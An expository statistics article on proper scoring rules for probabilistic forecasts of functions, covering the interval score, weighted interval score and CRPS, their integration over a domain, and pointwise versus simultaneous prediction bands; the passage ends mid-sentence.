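# The interval score and the energy score for probabilistic predictions of functions, and their approximation from samples

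## Forecasts of whole functions and what a score must do

A probabilistic forecast gives a probability distribution for an outcome instead of one best guess. The interval score and the energy score each compare such a forecast with the eventual outcome and give a single number, where lower is better. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) describes both scores for outcomes that are numbers or vectors. Many forecasts are of whole functions, and applying either score to them takes some care.

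A function-valued outcome assigns a number to every point of a domain. For tomorrow's air temperature at one weather station, the domain is the 24 hours of the day, and the outcome is a curve with a value at every instant. For the temperature across a country at noon, the domain is the country, and the outcome is a field with a value at every location. Instruments and computers record these functions at finitely many points, perhaps 144 readings a day or 10,000 map squares, but whoever keeps the record chooses that grid. Doubling the number of readings does not change the underlying function, so it should not change a sensible score much.

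A predictive distribution for a function includes a pointwise distribution at each point of the domain. This is a distribution on the number line for the function's value at that point, ignoring all other points. The predictive distribution also describes dependence, meaning how the values at different points vary together. For example, a hot noon is usually followed by a hot three o'clock, and a forecast can have the right temperature distribution for each hour but the wrong dependence between them.

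### How a forecast of a function arrives

Some forecasts are given as a formula, most commonly a Gaussian process, which is a random function whose values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The forecaster states a mean for every point and a covariance for every pair of points, which together determine the whole distribution, including the dependence between points. In *operator learning*, where a neural network learns to map the inputs of a differential equation to its solution, a forecaster may state only a separate normal distribution at each node of a mesh, leaving the dependence between nodes unspecified. *Geometry-Aware Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Operator Learning* (2026) describes its forecasts this way for some of its scores, and draws 50 sampled solutions for the energy score.

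Other forecasts give bounds. The 10% quantile of a temperature forecast is the value that the temperature falls below with probability 10%. A central 80% interval runs from the 10% quantile to the 90% quantile, leaving 10% of the probability on each side. In general, a central interval at level 1 − α runs from the α/2 quantile to the 1 − α/2 quantile. Computing the interval at every point of the domain and shading the area between the two bounds gives a band, a common way to draw an uncertain curve.

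The third form is an ensemble of M sampled functions on a grid. Kundu and Linero (2026), in *Conditional Distribution Estimation for Functional Responses with Random Forests*, produce such forecasts for daily activity curves from accelerometers. Their method grows many decision trees on past data. For a new person, it weights each previously observed curve by how often the trees place the person it came from in the same group as the new person. The forecast is the weighted collection of observed curves.

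Samples are more versatile than bounds. Anyone with an ensemble can estimate the distribution of the day's maximum by taking the maximum of each sampled curve, and can also compute the pointwise quantiles. A band is not enough to recover the distribution of the curves, because many different random functions share the same band.

### Scoring rules and propriety

A scoring rule is a function S(P, y) that takes the forecast distribution P and the outcome y and returns a penalty. One outcome is weak evidence about a distribution, so the theory works with the expected score:

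S(P, Q) = E[S(P, Y)], where Y has distribution Q.

This is the average penalty that forecast P would collect if outcomes really came from Q. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for all P and Q,

so that nobody can lower their expected penalty by issuing something other than the true distribution. It is strictly proper if equality holds only when P = Q. Strictly speaking, "all P and Q" means all distributions in some stated class, such as those with a finite mean. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, use this penalty convention. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their formulas appear here with the sign reversed.

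Strict propriety is especially important when the outcome is a function, because a score can be proper and still ignore the dependence between the function's values at different points. Squared error, (y − µ)² with µ the forecast mean, has a similar limitation for a single number. It is proper because its expected value is the true variance plus the squared error in the mean, which is lowest when the mean is right. But every forecast with the right mean gets the same expected score, however badly it misstates the spread.

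In practice, an evaluator averages a forecaster's penalties over many forecasts. Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the average of a proper score is proper even if the true distribution differs from day to day, because the inequality holds for each day and therefore for the sum. Meteorologists often rescale an average score against that of a reference forecast to obtain a "skill score", but Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper.

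Propriety guarantees only that the true distribution does at least as well in expectation as any other forecast, but the forecasts compared in practice are all somewhat wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that two proper scores can rank a pair of imperfect forecasts differently, even with unlimited data. Choosing a score therefore means deciding which errors matter more.

### A score that pays for false confidence

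Lindgren's example of an improper score is (y − µ)² + σ², which penalizes both error and spread by adding the forecast's variance to the squared error. Suppose that tomorrow's noon temperature has a normal distribution with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, and that the forecaster knows this. If the forecaster states a mean of 20, the expected squared error is 9 whatever σ they state, so they minimize the expected penalty by stating σ = 0 instead of the true value, 3.

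| Stated standard deviation | Expected (y − µ)² + σ² | Expected (y − µ)²/σ² + log σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 9 | infinite |
| 1 °C | 10 | 9.00 |
| 3 °C (the truth) | 18 | 3.20 |
| 6 °C | 45 | 3.83 |

Lower scores are better, yet the honest forecast scores 18 and the absurd one, which puts all its probability on exactly 20 °C, scores 9. The last column shows the Dawid–Sebastiani score, a proper alternative that also uses the squared error and the stated variance. It divides the squared error by the variance, so overconfidence increases the penalty for each error, and the honest forecast now has the lowest score. Gneiting and Raftery identify the improper score with the *predictive model choice criterion*, a measure of model fit that was attracting interest among statisticians when they wrote.

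The improper score strikes the wrong balance between calibration and sharpness. Calibration is statistical agreement between forecast probabilities and outcomes. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast of rain, and likewise for every other stated probability. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is. It depends only on the forecast, so anyone can measure it before the outcome is known.

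Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as making the predictive distribution as sharp as possible, subject to calibration. Their example of a calibrated forecast that isn't sharp predicts Seattle's maximum temperature on 4 July from the historical record for that date. It is calibrated by construction, but it is often wide because it uses no information about this year's weather. The forecaster who states σ = 0 gives a forecast that is sharp but not calibrated.

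### Why the logarithmic score does not carry over

For single numbers, the logarithmic score −log p(y), where p is the forecast's probability density, is strictly proper. Fitting a model by minimising this score is the same as maximum likelihood estimation. Without the logarithm, the score would not be proper. If the truth is a standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and the penalty is −p(y), a forecaster who issues the true distribution averages −0.28. One who issues the uniform distribution on (−0.5, 0.5) averages a lower penalty, −0.38, even though about 62% of outcomes fall where that forecast has zero density. Under the logarithmic score, the first such outcome would bring an infinite penalty.

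The obstacle to using −log p(y) for functions is the density p. A density is the probability of a tiny region divided by the region's volume, and as *Applied Measure Theory for Probabilistic Modeling* (2021) explains, it has meaning only relative to a base measure, a notion of volume chosen beforehand. The usual base measure is length on a line and area in a plane. Neither changes when a region is shifted, but function spaces have no useful measure with this property.

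The reason is geometric and depends on the distance between functions. The L2 norm of a function f is the square root of the integral of f² over the domain, and the L2 distance between two functions is the norm of their difference. If the day has length 1, a temperature curve that is 2 °C too warm all day is at distance 2 from the true curve, as is one that is 4 °C too warm for a quarter of the day and correct otherwise.

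The ball of all functions within distance 1 of zero contains infinitely many perpendicular functions of norm 1, such as scaled sine waves of increasing frequency. *An introduction to Malliavin calculus* (2025) places a small ball of radius 1/4 three quarters of the way from zero to each of these functions. Every small ball fits inside the large one, and no two overlap, because their centres are about 1.06 apart. A uniform volume would have to give all the small balls the same size. If that size is positive, the large ball has infinite volume, and the same argument works at any radius. If it is zero, the whole space has volume zero, because countably many such balls cover it. Neither case gives a volume that we can divide by.

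Densities can be measured against a chosen Gaussian distribution instead of a uniform one, but this fails for some very ordinary pairs of forecasts. *Stochastic Interpolants in Hilbert Spaces* (2026) invokes the Feldman–Hájek theorem, by which two Gaussian distributions on such a space either assign probability zero to the same events or are concentrated on disjoint sets of functions. In infinite dimensions, rescaling the covariance is enough to separate them. A random function of this kind has infinitely many independent coefficients, and their average squared size, after standardising, determines the scale exactly. A forecast that is correct except for a spread 10% too large therefore has no density relative to the true distribution.

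On a finite grid, the same problem appears as a penalty that grows with the number of coefficients. Suppose the forecast involves n independent coefficients with true standard deviation 1, and the forecaster states 1.1 for all of them. The expected logarithmic score then exceeds its minimum by about 0.0085n, which is 0.85 for 100 coefficients and 85 for 10,000.

Delaigle and Hall (2010), in *Defining probability density for a distribution of random functions*, examine another way to define a density, one that doesn't use volume. They take the probability that the random function X falls within distance h of a given function x, divide it by a function of h alone, and let h shrink. In finitely many dimensions this recovers the density, but they show that for random functions no divisor works in general. As h shrinks, more and more coefficients of x affect the probability, and their combined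 effect typically grows without limit.

They offer a substitute, the average log-density of the first r coefficients in a principal component expansion, which breaks the random function into uncorrelated parts ordered by variance. This average can compare how typical two functions are under one distribution. They caution that it cannot in general compare different distributions, which a scoring rule must do.

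A logarithmic score can still be applied at each grid point separately, but adding up the pointwise scores does not assess dependence between points. The forecast density is also often missing, since an ensemble of M curves is a set of isolated functions with no density around them. Kundu and Linero face this situation and use the energy score, which requires only distances between functions. The interval score requires even less, only two quantiles at each point.

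### Two functions with the same band

Two random functions will serve as the test case for both scores. Both are defined on a domain of total size 1, divided into n equal cells. Function A has the same value in every cell, drawn once from N(0, 1), so its graph is a flat line at a random height. Function B has an independent draw from N(0, 1) in each cell, so its graph jumps at every cell boundary.

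A and B both have the distribution N(0, 1) in every cell, with the same quantiles and the same central 90% interval, from −1.645 to 1.645. They differ in the dependence between cells, as any two cells have correlation 1 under A and 0 under B.

The difference matters when a question involves more than one cell. The average over the domain has standard deviation 1 under A but 1/√n under B, which is 0.1 for 100 cells. With 100 cells, the chance that the function rises above 2 somewhere is about 2.3% under A and 90% under B. Someone planning for total heating demand and someone worried about a single burst pipe would both need to know whether A or B applies.

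The logarithmic score does not help even here. With two cells, A puts all its probability on the diagonal of a plane, where both coordinates are equal. The diagonal has zero area, so A has no density on the plane, although B does.

A and B are extremes, but milder versions occur in realistic tests. One of Kundu and Linero's simulations draws curves from a Gaussian process with mean 0 and variance 1 at every point, and changes only the length scale, the distance over which nearby values stay similar. Across the cases they plot, the length scale falls from about 0.34 of the domain to 0.07. The curves go from varying slowly to varying rapidly, but the true 10th–90th percentile band is ±1.28 in every case.

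## The interval score at a single point

At one point of the domain, a band reduces to two numbers, l and u, which the forecaster states as the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the outcome y. The interval score of this pair is

IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(l − y) if y < l,
IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) if l ≤ y ≤ u,
IS(l, u; y) = (u − l) + (2/α)(y − u) if y > u.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% interval of 10 to 20 °C for the noon temperature. Here α = 0.1, so 2/α = 20. If the temperature is anywhere in the interval, the score is the interval's width, 10. If the temperature is 23 °C, which is 3 degrees above the interval, the miss adds 20 × 3 = 60, and the score is 70.

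Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972 used the interval score in the form of a utility function, and some authors still call it the Winkler score. In 1995 Hamill and Wilks used an equivalent score for 50% intervals and remarked that "a strategy for gaming" it "was not obvious". Gneiting and Raftery, who recount this history, introduced the name "interval score" and showed that the score is proper, which explains why Hamill and Wilks had found no such strategy.

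### Why the best bounds are quantiles

The proof splits the score into one loss for each bound. The pinball loss, or quantile loss, of a stated value q at level τ is

ρ_τ(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

Plotted against y, it is a lopsided V with its lowest point at q. At τ = 0.95, an outcome one degree above q costs 0.95 and an outcome one degree below costs 0.05, so it is much worse to state q too low than too high. The interval score is a multiple of two of these losses:

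IS(l, u; y) = (2/α) [ρ_{α/2}(l, y) + ρ_{1−α/2}(u, y)].

For an outcome y inside the interval, the losses for the lower and upper bounds are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. For an outcome above u, the loss for the lower bound is still (α/2)(y − l), but the loss for the upper bound is (1 − α/2)(y − u), and the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the interval score in both cases, and the case of an outcome below l follows by symmetry.

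One loss contains only l and the other only u, so the forecaster can minimise them separately. Let G(x) be the true probability that the outcome is at most x, and suppose that it has a density g. The expected pinball loss is

E ρ_τ(q, Y) = (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^{q} (q − y) g(y) dy + τ ∫_{q}^{∞} (y − q) g(y) dy,

and its derivative with respect to q is

(1 − τ) G(q) − τ (1 − G(q)) = G(q) − τ.

The derivative is negative when G(q) is below τ and positive when G(q) is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the τ quantile and then rises. The optimal l is therefore the α/2 quantile, and the optimal u is the 1 − α/2 quantile.

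Gneiting and Raftery prove the result without assuming a density. Brehmer and Gneiting (*Scoring Interval Forecasts*, 2020) call the interval score *strictly consistent* for this pair of quantiles, meaning that any other pair has a higher expected score. The outcome must have a finite mean, and if a quantile is not unique, all its valid values give the same expected score.

The factor 2/α comes from the same calculation. Suppose the upper bound is 20 °C and the temperature has an 8% chance of exceeding it. Raising the bound by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the width every time. With 2/α = 20, it also reduces the penalty by 20 × 0.1 = 2 on roughly 8% of occasions, an average reduction of about 0.16, so the forecaster should raise the bound. The average reduction shrinks as the bound rises, and it equals the added width when the chance of exceeding the bound is 5%.

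With a penalty factor λ, a forecaster does best to put the bound where the probability beyond it is 1/λ. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) uses separate factors λ_l and λ_u for the two sides. Any factors with 1/λ_l + 1/λ_u = α lead to an interval with coverage 1 − α, and setting both to 2/α splits the misses equally between the two sides. Setting both to 1/α would give a forecaster asked for a 90% interval a reason to state an 80% one.

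If l and u are the true quantiles, the expected score is the mean of the outcomes above u minus the mean of the outcomes below l. For a noon temperature with mean 20 °C and standard deviation 3 °C, the true 90% interval is 9.9 degrees wide and has an expected score of 12.4, about a fifth of which comes from penalties for misses.

### What two quantiles leave open

Two forecasts with the same α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles get the same interval score for every outcome. For example, the central 90% interval is about ±1.645 for the standard normal distribution, for the uniform distribution on (−1.83, 1.83), and for the distribution that puts probability one half on each of −1.645 and 1.645. The interval score is therefore proper but not strictly proper as a score for whole distributions.

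With whole-number outcomes, the equal-tailed interval may not be unique. Brehmer and Gneiting consider a count that equals 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1. At α = 0.2, the intervals [1, 2], [0, 2], [1, 3] and [0, 3] all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage ranges from 80% to 100%. All four are equal-tailed intervals, so any consistent score has the same expected value for each of them.

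Other scores besides the interval score lead to the same two quantiles. For example, an evaluator can compute the interval score from the logarithms of l, u and y, because the quantile of a logarithm is the logarithm of the quantile. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) does this to score language models on 1,000 forecasting questions, so that questions with huge answers do not dominate the average. In its results, GPT-5.4's 90% intervals contained the answer slightly more often than GPT-5.1's (75.3% against 74.6%), but GPT-5.1 had the better score.

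An interval score in degrees Celsius is the same in kelvins, because adding 273.15 to l, u and y changes neither the width nor the miss. A score based on logarithms is not invariant to such shifts. Brehmer and Gneiting show that, within the standard family of consistent scores for equal-tailed intervals, only the interval score has this invariance and treats the two sides equally, up to rescaling and terms that depend on the outcome alone.

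### Equal tails or the shortest interval

Many intervals contain 90% of a distribution's probability. The equal-tailed one is the shortest when the density is symmetric with a single peak, but not when it is skewed. Askanazi and colleagues illustrate this with a beta distribution on [0, 1], whose density falls steadily from its peak at 0. They compare the shortest 75% interval with a version of the equal-tailed interval with both ends moved to the right. The table adds the correct equal-tailed interval, with expected scores calculated from the distribution.

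| 75% interval | Bounds | True coverage | Width | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0 to 0.129 | 75% | 0.129 | 0.288 |
| Equal-tailed | 0.013 to 0.188 | 75% | 0.174 | 0.255 |
| Equal-tailed, ends moved | 0.023 to 0.214 | 70% | 0.190 | 0.262 |

The moved interval is longer than the shortest one and covers less, yet it has a better expected score because its ends are closer to the 12.5% and 87.5% quantiles. Askanazi and colleagues see this as a serious problem for someone who receives two sets of "75% intervals" without knowing which quantiles the forecasters meant. They looked for a score that could be computed without knowing the true distribution and that the shortest correct interval would minimise, but every candidate they tried failed.

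Brehmer and Gneiting then proved that no such score exists for many realistic classes of distributions. One of their examples, which they take from Frongillo and Kash, shows why. The first distribution puts 80% of its probability evenly on [0, 1] and the other 20% evenly on [2, 5], so its shortest 80% interval is [0, 1]. The second spreads the 80% evenly over [0, 2] instead, so its shortest 80% interval is [0, 2]. If we draw from the second distribution with a small probability ε and from the first otherwise, the interval [0, 1] holds slightly less than 80% of the mixture's probability, so the mixture's shortest 80% interval is [0, 2], however small ε is.

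A strictly consistent score would have to give [0, 1] a lower expected penalty than [0, 2] under the first distribution. Expected penalties change gradually with ε, so for a small enough ε, [0, 1] would still have the lower expected penalty under the mixture. This contradicts strict consistency, because the correct answer under the mixture is [0, 2].

The result covers any class that contains a suitable distribution with gaps, its shifted and rescaled versions, and their mixtures. It also covers the class of single-peaked distributions of a count. Brehmer and Gneiting leave the question open for mixtures of normal distributions, which have no gaps.

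The interval score gives forecasters the right incentive when the evaluator can specify in advance which quantiles the bounds should be. In that case, Askanazi and colleagues' conclusion that forecasters might do better to abandon intervals and issue full densities seems too strong. Equal-tailed intervals also remain equal-tailed when the quantity and the bounds are transformed by the same increasing function. For example, if [a, b] is the equal-tailed interval for a positive quantity, [a², b²] is the equal-tailed interval for its square. The shortest interval does not generally have this property.

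### Criteria built from width and coverage

A common alternative is to measure the average width of the intervals and their coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside, and to combine the two. Khosravi and colleagues proposed the *coverage width-based criterion*, or CWC. It equals the average width W if the coverage c reaches the nominal level 1 − α. If c falls short, it equals

W × (1 + exp(η(1 − α − c))),

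where η is a positive constant that the user chooses. Lower values are better. As *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the aim was to fix a flaw of coverage alone, which anyone can raise by making the intervals wider.

The criterion is not proper, and Pinson and Tastu (2014) give a counterexample in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*. Their outcomes lie between 0 and 1 with density 12(x − ½)², so they cluster near the two ends. The true central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and has a CWC of 0.966. A second forecaster states [0, 1] on a random 90% of occasions and the single point 0.5 on the rest. These intervals also cover 90% of outcomes, but their average width is only 0.9, so they get a better CWC. The interval score favours the true interval, which has an expected score of 0.98, compared with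 1.65 for the random ones.

The CWC has other weaknesses. A forecaster who always gives a single point as the interval has W = 0 and therefore a CWC of 0, the lowest possible value, even if no outcome hits the point. The CWC also roughly doubles as soon as coverage drops below the nominal level. If the true intervals in Pinson and Tastu's example contain 900 of 1,000 outcomes, the CWC is 0.966, but if they contain 899, it is 1.98 for η = 50. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) still uses the CWC as its primary evaluation metric, also with η = 50.

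Adding width and coverage fails for a different reason. Suppose the penalty is 0.1 for each degree of width, minus 1 if the interval contains the outcome. For a normally distributed temperature with standard deviation 1 °C, the correct 90% interval has an expected penalty of 0.33 − 0.9 = −0.57, which is better than the expected penalty of 0 for a single point. With a standard deviation of 3 °C, the correct interval's expected penalty is 0.99 − 0.9 = 0.09, which is worse than the single point's. The forecaster then has a reason to report a single point instead of the correct interval, claiming complete certainty when the temperature is more uncertain.

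Casella, Hwang and Robert (1993) investigated this behaviour in *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation*, and Askanazi and colleagues call it Casella's paradox. The interval score avoids it because the penalty for a miss is in the same units as the width. If every temperature is three times as far from the mean, the width and the distance of each miss both triple.

Evaluators can also report coverage and average width separately, but a forecaster can still make these two numbers look better than they should. *Questioning the Coverage-Length Metric in Conformal Prediction* (Min, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes two doctors who know that 60% of patients recover within 4 years and 80% within 5. Alice tells every patient 0 to 4 years. Bob tells a random three quarters of his patients 0 to 5 years and tells the rest that they will recover at once. Both doctors' intervals cover 60%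 of patients, but Bob's are 3.75 years wide on average instead of 4.

A simulation by Gneiting and Raftery shows that a forecaster can exploit the same weakness without any randomness. In their time series, the next value has a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation depend on the current value, so some steps are much harder to predict than others. They compared three kinds of 95% interval over 100,000 steps.

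| 95% interval | Coverage | Average width | Average interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quantiles given the current value | 95.01% | 4.00 | 9.55 |
| Same interval at every step | 95.08% | 5.45 | 16.09 |
| Smallest average width for 95% coverage | 94.98% | 3.79 | 10.64 |

Someone comparing only coverage and width would pick the last row. Those intervals have a low average width because they shrink to a single point when the next value is most uncertain, and higher coverage at the steps that are easier to predict makes up for the misses. The interval score is computed separately at each step, so a wide interval at one step does not offset a large miss at another.

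### From one interval to the whole distribution

Scoring intervals at several levels checks more of the distribution. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub asked research teams for a median and 11 central intervals, with levels from 10% to 98%. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, describe the *weighted interval score* for such forecasts. With K intervals at levels 1 − α₁, …, 1 − α_K and median m, it is

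WIS = [½|y − m| + Σ_k (α_k/2) IS_k] / (K + ½),

where IS_k is the interval score of the k-th interval. Any non-negative weights would keep the score proper, but these have a particular advantage. The weight α_k/2 cancels the factor 2/α_k in the interval score and leaves the plain sum of two pinball losses. The term ½|y − m| is the pinball loss of the median. The weighted interval score is therefore twice the average of 2K + 1 pinball losses, one for each stated quantile.

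As the levels fill the range from 0 to 1 evenly, this average becomes an integral. Let F be the forecast's distribution function and q_τ its τ quantile. For levels τ above F(y), the quantile is above the outcome and the pinball loss is (1 − τ)(q_τ − y). The distance q_τ − y is the length of the stretch of points x above y where F(x) < τ. Integrating over τ first, each x above y therefore contributes

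∫_{F(x)}^{1} (1 − τ) dτ = ½(1 − F(x))².

By the same reasoning, each x below y contributes ½F(x)². Doubling gives

2 ∫_0^1 ρ_τ(q_τ, y) dτ = ∫_{−∞}^{y} F(x)² dx + ∫_{y}^{∞} (1 − F(x))² dx.

The right-hand side is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). *The theory of proper scoring rules*, in the documentation of the forecast-scoring library scoringrules, describes the CRPS as the score for a yes-or-no forecast added up over all thresholds. For each threshold x, the yes-or-no forecast is the probability that the outcome is at most x, and the score is its squared error. For a forecast of a single point, the CRPS is the absolute error.

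The left-hand side shows why the CRPS is strictly proper for distributions with a finite mean. The true quantile minimises the expected pinball loss at every level, so a forecast attains the lowest expected CRPS only if its quantiles are correct at almost every level, and it is then the true distribution. With a single interval, different forecast distributions can tie for the lowest expected score.

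The Hub's 23 quantiles already come close to this limit. For a standard normal forecast and an outcome of 0, the weighted interval score is 0.213 and the CRPS is 0.234. For an outcome of 3, they are 2.25 and 2.44. The weighted score is 8 or 9% lower in these cases because the Hub's levels are unevenly spaced, with four extra levels in the tails. The difference hardly affects comparisons in practice. When Bracher and colleagues scored 26 influenza models from the 2016–17 season, the average weighted interval score and the average CRPS agreed almost perfectly.

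The weighted score also separates into the average width of the intervals, a penalty for outcomes above them, and a penalty for outcomes below them. This helps explain why models score differently. Two of the influenza models issued similarly wide intervals for the week ahead, but one had an average score of 0.35 percentage points and the other 0.25, because the first had larger penalties for misses.

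All these scores depend on how far the outcome is from the stated quantiles, unlike the logarithmic score, which depends only on the forecast density at the outcome. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of the number of hospital beds needed on a given day, one with mean 60 and standard deviation 31, the other with mean 80 and standard deviation 27. If 190 patients need beds, the logarithmic score is slightly better for the first forecast (9.37 against 9.69), because its wider spread gave 190 a slightly higher probability. The weighted interval score is better for the second (87.8 against 103.9), because its quantiles are closer to 190. A hospital that prepared for the 95% quantile would have had 128 beds under the second forecast and 118 under the first.

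Bracher and colleagues consider this sensitivity to distance reasonable for public health planning, but note that the logarithmic score may suit cases where a single badly misguided forecast is very harmful. Epidemic forecasters have largely adopted the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) calls the field's de facto standard. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) uses the Hub's 11 levels and also reports the 80% interval score separately.

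## Integrating the interval score over a domain

Let l(x) and u(x) be the lower and upper bounds of a band at each point x of a domain D. Once the outcome function y(x) is known, an evaluator can compute the interval score at each point and add up the results. This gives the integrated interval score,

IIS(l, u; y) = ∫_D IS(l(x), u(x); y(x)) w(dx),

where w is a weight measure, which assigns a non-negative weight to each part of the domain. For a day's temperature curve, w could be duration, so that each hour has weight 1/24. For a map, it could be area or population. With a total weight of 1, the integral is a weighted average in the units of the outcome.

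Suppose the 90% band runs from 10 to 20 °C all day, and the temperature is 23 °C for a quarter of the day and inside the band otherwise. The interval score is 70 during the warm quarter and 10 for the rest, so the integrated score is 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 10 = 25. On a grid, the integral becomes a weighted sum over the grid points.

### Propriety

Let Y be the random outcome function. The proof exchanges the expectation and the integral:

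E ∫_D IS(l(x), u(x); Y(x)) w(dx) = ∫_D E IS(l(x), u(x); Y(x)) w(dx).

Tonelli's theorem permits this for any non-negative integrand, and the interval score is never negative when l ≤ u. The theorem also requires Y(x) to be jointly measurable in x and in the random draw, which is true of every random function with continuous paths.

The right-hand side integrates the expected interval score at each point x. The α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of Y(x) minimise that score at each x, so the two quantile functions minimise the integral. The best bounds at noon do not depend on the bounds stated for midnight, so the forecaster cannot lower the expected score by stating worse bounds in one part of the domain.

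This minimum must be finite, or the score could not separate good bands from bad ones. A sufficient condition is

∫_D E|Y(x)| w(dx) < ∞.

To see why, consider the band l = u = 0. Its interval score at x is (2/α)|Y(x)|, and the true quantiles have an expected score at least as low. If the total weight is finite, it is enough that the L2 norm of Y, weighted by w, has a finite mean.

For any other band, let d(x) be the amount by which its expected score at x exceeds the minimum. Since d(x) is never negative, its integral is zero only if d(x) = 0 everywhere except on a set of weight zero. The minimisers are therefore exactly the bands whose bounds are correct pointwise quantiles at almost every point under w. If w is duration, a wrong bound at a single instant does not change the expected integrated score. If the evaluator puts all the weight on 144 readings a day, the bounds between readings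 do not affect the score.

### Dependence drops out

The expected score depends only on the pointwise distributions, so it is the same for function A, the flat line, and function B, with its independent cells. Their shared 90% band, ±1.645, has an expected integrated score of 4.13 whichever is true. A forecaster who believes in A and one who believes in B would state the same bounds and get the same score for every outcome, so the score could not distinguish them with any amount of data.

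Using more levels does not help distinguish A from B. Integrating the pointwise weighted interval score or CRPS over the domain would take into account the rest of each cell's distribution, but that distribution is N(0, 1) for both A and B.

Dependence does affect how much the score varies between outcomes. Under A, a single draw determines whether the whole line is inside or outside the band, and the integrated score has a standard deviation of 3.4. Under B with 100 cells, the line is outside the band in about ten cells for each outcome, and the standard deviation is 0.34. To estimate the expected score with a standard error of 0.1, an evaluator would need about 1,180 curves under A but only 12 under B. A fine grid can therefore make the amount of evidence seem larger than it is, since 10,000 readings of one smooth curve may contain little more information than a single observation.

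### Pointwise and simultaneous bands

The bands so far are pointwise: at each x, the interval contains Y(x) with probability 1 − α. A simultaneous band contains the entire curve with that probability,

P(l(x) ≤ Y(x) ≤ u(x) for all x in D) = 1 − α.

For A the two properties coincide, because a flat line that is inside the band in one cell is inside it in every cell. For B with n cells, the pointwise 90% band contains the whole function with probability 0.9ⁿ. A simultaneous 90% band of constant width must be wider, extending to ±c, where c is the value for which each cell stays inside with probability 0.9^(1/n).

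| Cells in B | Chance that ±1.645 contains the whole function | Simultaneous 90% band | Its expected integrated score at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | ±1.645 | 4.13 |
| 10 | 35% | ±2.56 | 5.19 |
| 100 | 0.003% | ±3.28 | 6.56 |

The simultaneous band for 100 cells contains all 100 values with its stated probability, yet it scores worse than the pointwise band, 6.56 against 4.13. The expected integrated score at α = 0.1 is lowest when the band uses the 5% and 95% quantiles in each cell, and this band uses the 0.05% and 99.95% quantiles. Someone who needs a temperature to stay within limits all day should still prefer the simultaneous band. It would have the best possible expected score at α = 0.00105, its miss rate in a single cell, but an evaluator can't work out that level without knowing the dependence between cells.

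Diquigiovanni, Fontana and Vantini (2021), in *The Importance of Being a Band*, construct simultaneous bands from data without assuming a particular distribution. They set aside some curves for calibration and measure the largest distance between each curve and a point forecast. The band is the forecast plus or minus k, where k is one of the larger of these distances. With 99 calibration curves and α = 0.1, k is the 90th smallest distance, and the band contains a new curve with probability exactly 90%. This guarantee assumes that the curves are independent draws from one distribution and that the distances have a continuous joint distribution.

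Such a band is equally wide everywhere, even where the function is easy to predict. Lei, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2013), in *A Conformal Prediction Approach to Explore Functional Data*, remarked that a band based on a curve's largest absolute value is usually too wide to be of much use. Diquigiovanni and colleagues therefore also allow the width to vary over the domain. Paparoditis and Shang (2020), in *Bootstrap Prediction Bands for Functional Time Series*, divide the prediction error at each point by its estimated standard deviation before taking the maximum, which makes the band narrower where errors are usually small.

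### Choosing the weights

The weights change the ranking of imperfect bands but not which band is best, as long as every region has some weight and the forecaster can choose the bounds freely at each point. If Y(x) is normal with standard deviation σ(x), the correct 90% interval has an expected score of 4.13σ(x), so regions where σ(x) is large dominate an unweighted integral.

On a hypothetical map that is half sea and half land, the standard deviation of temperature is 1 °C over the sea and 5 °C over land. One forecaster's intervals are twice the correct width over the sea, and another's are 50% too wide over land. Both forecasters' intervals are otherwise correct.

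| Forecast | Expected score, sea | Expected score, inland | Average | Average after dividing by σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct everywhere | 4.1 | 20.6 | 12.4 | 4.13 |
| Twice the width over the sea | 6.6 | 20.6 | 13.6 | 5.36 |
| 50% too wide inland | 4.1 | 25.1 | 14.6 | 4.57 |

The unweighted average favours the forecaster with the larger relative error, because that error is over the sea. Dividing by σ reverses the ranking. Which ranking is better depends on the use. A power company may care about errors in degrees wherever they occur, whereas a climate scientist may want each region's errors measured relative to its usual variability.

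Standardising l, u and y by a fixed scale s(x), such as the standard deviation of past data at x, divides the interval score at x by s(x). This is the same as replacing the weight w(dx) by w(dx)/s(x), so the score remains proper. Changing units from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies every score by 1.8 and does not change the ranking of predictions. However, if the function has a temperature part and a pressure part, changing the units of only one changes their relative weights.

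Transforming the outcome has a more complicated effect. Suppose the death rate is 0.0001 at age 10 and 0.1 at age 90, and a forecaster's upper bound is 20% above the lower bound at both ages. The interval at age 90 is about 1,000 times as wide on the original scale, but the two widths are equal on a logarithmic scale. As at a single point, the logarithmic version is proper, but it penalises relative errors and can rank forecasters differently. It also fails if nobody of some age dies that year, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

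Weights that depend on the outcome generally destroy propriety. If the evaluator multiplies the score at x by v(Y(x)), and Y(x) has density g, the expected score becomes

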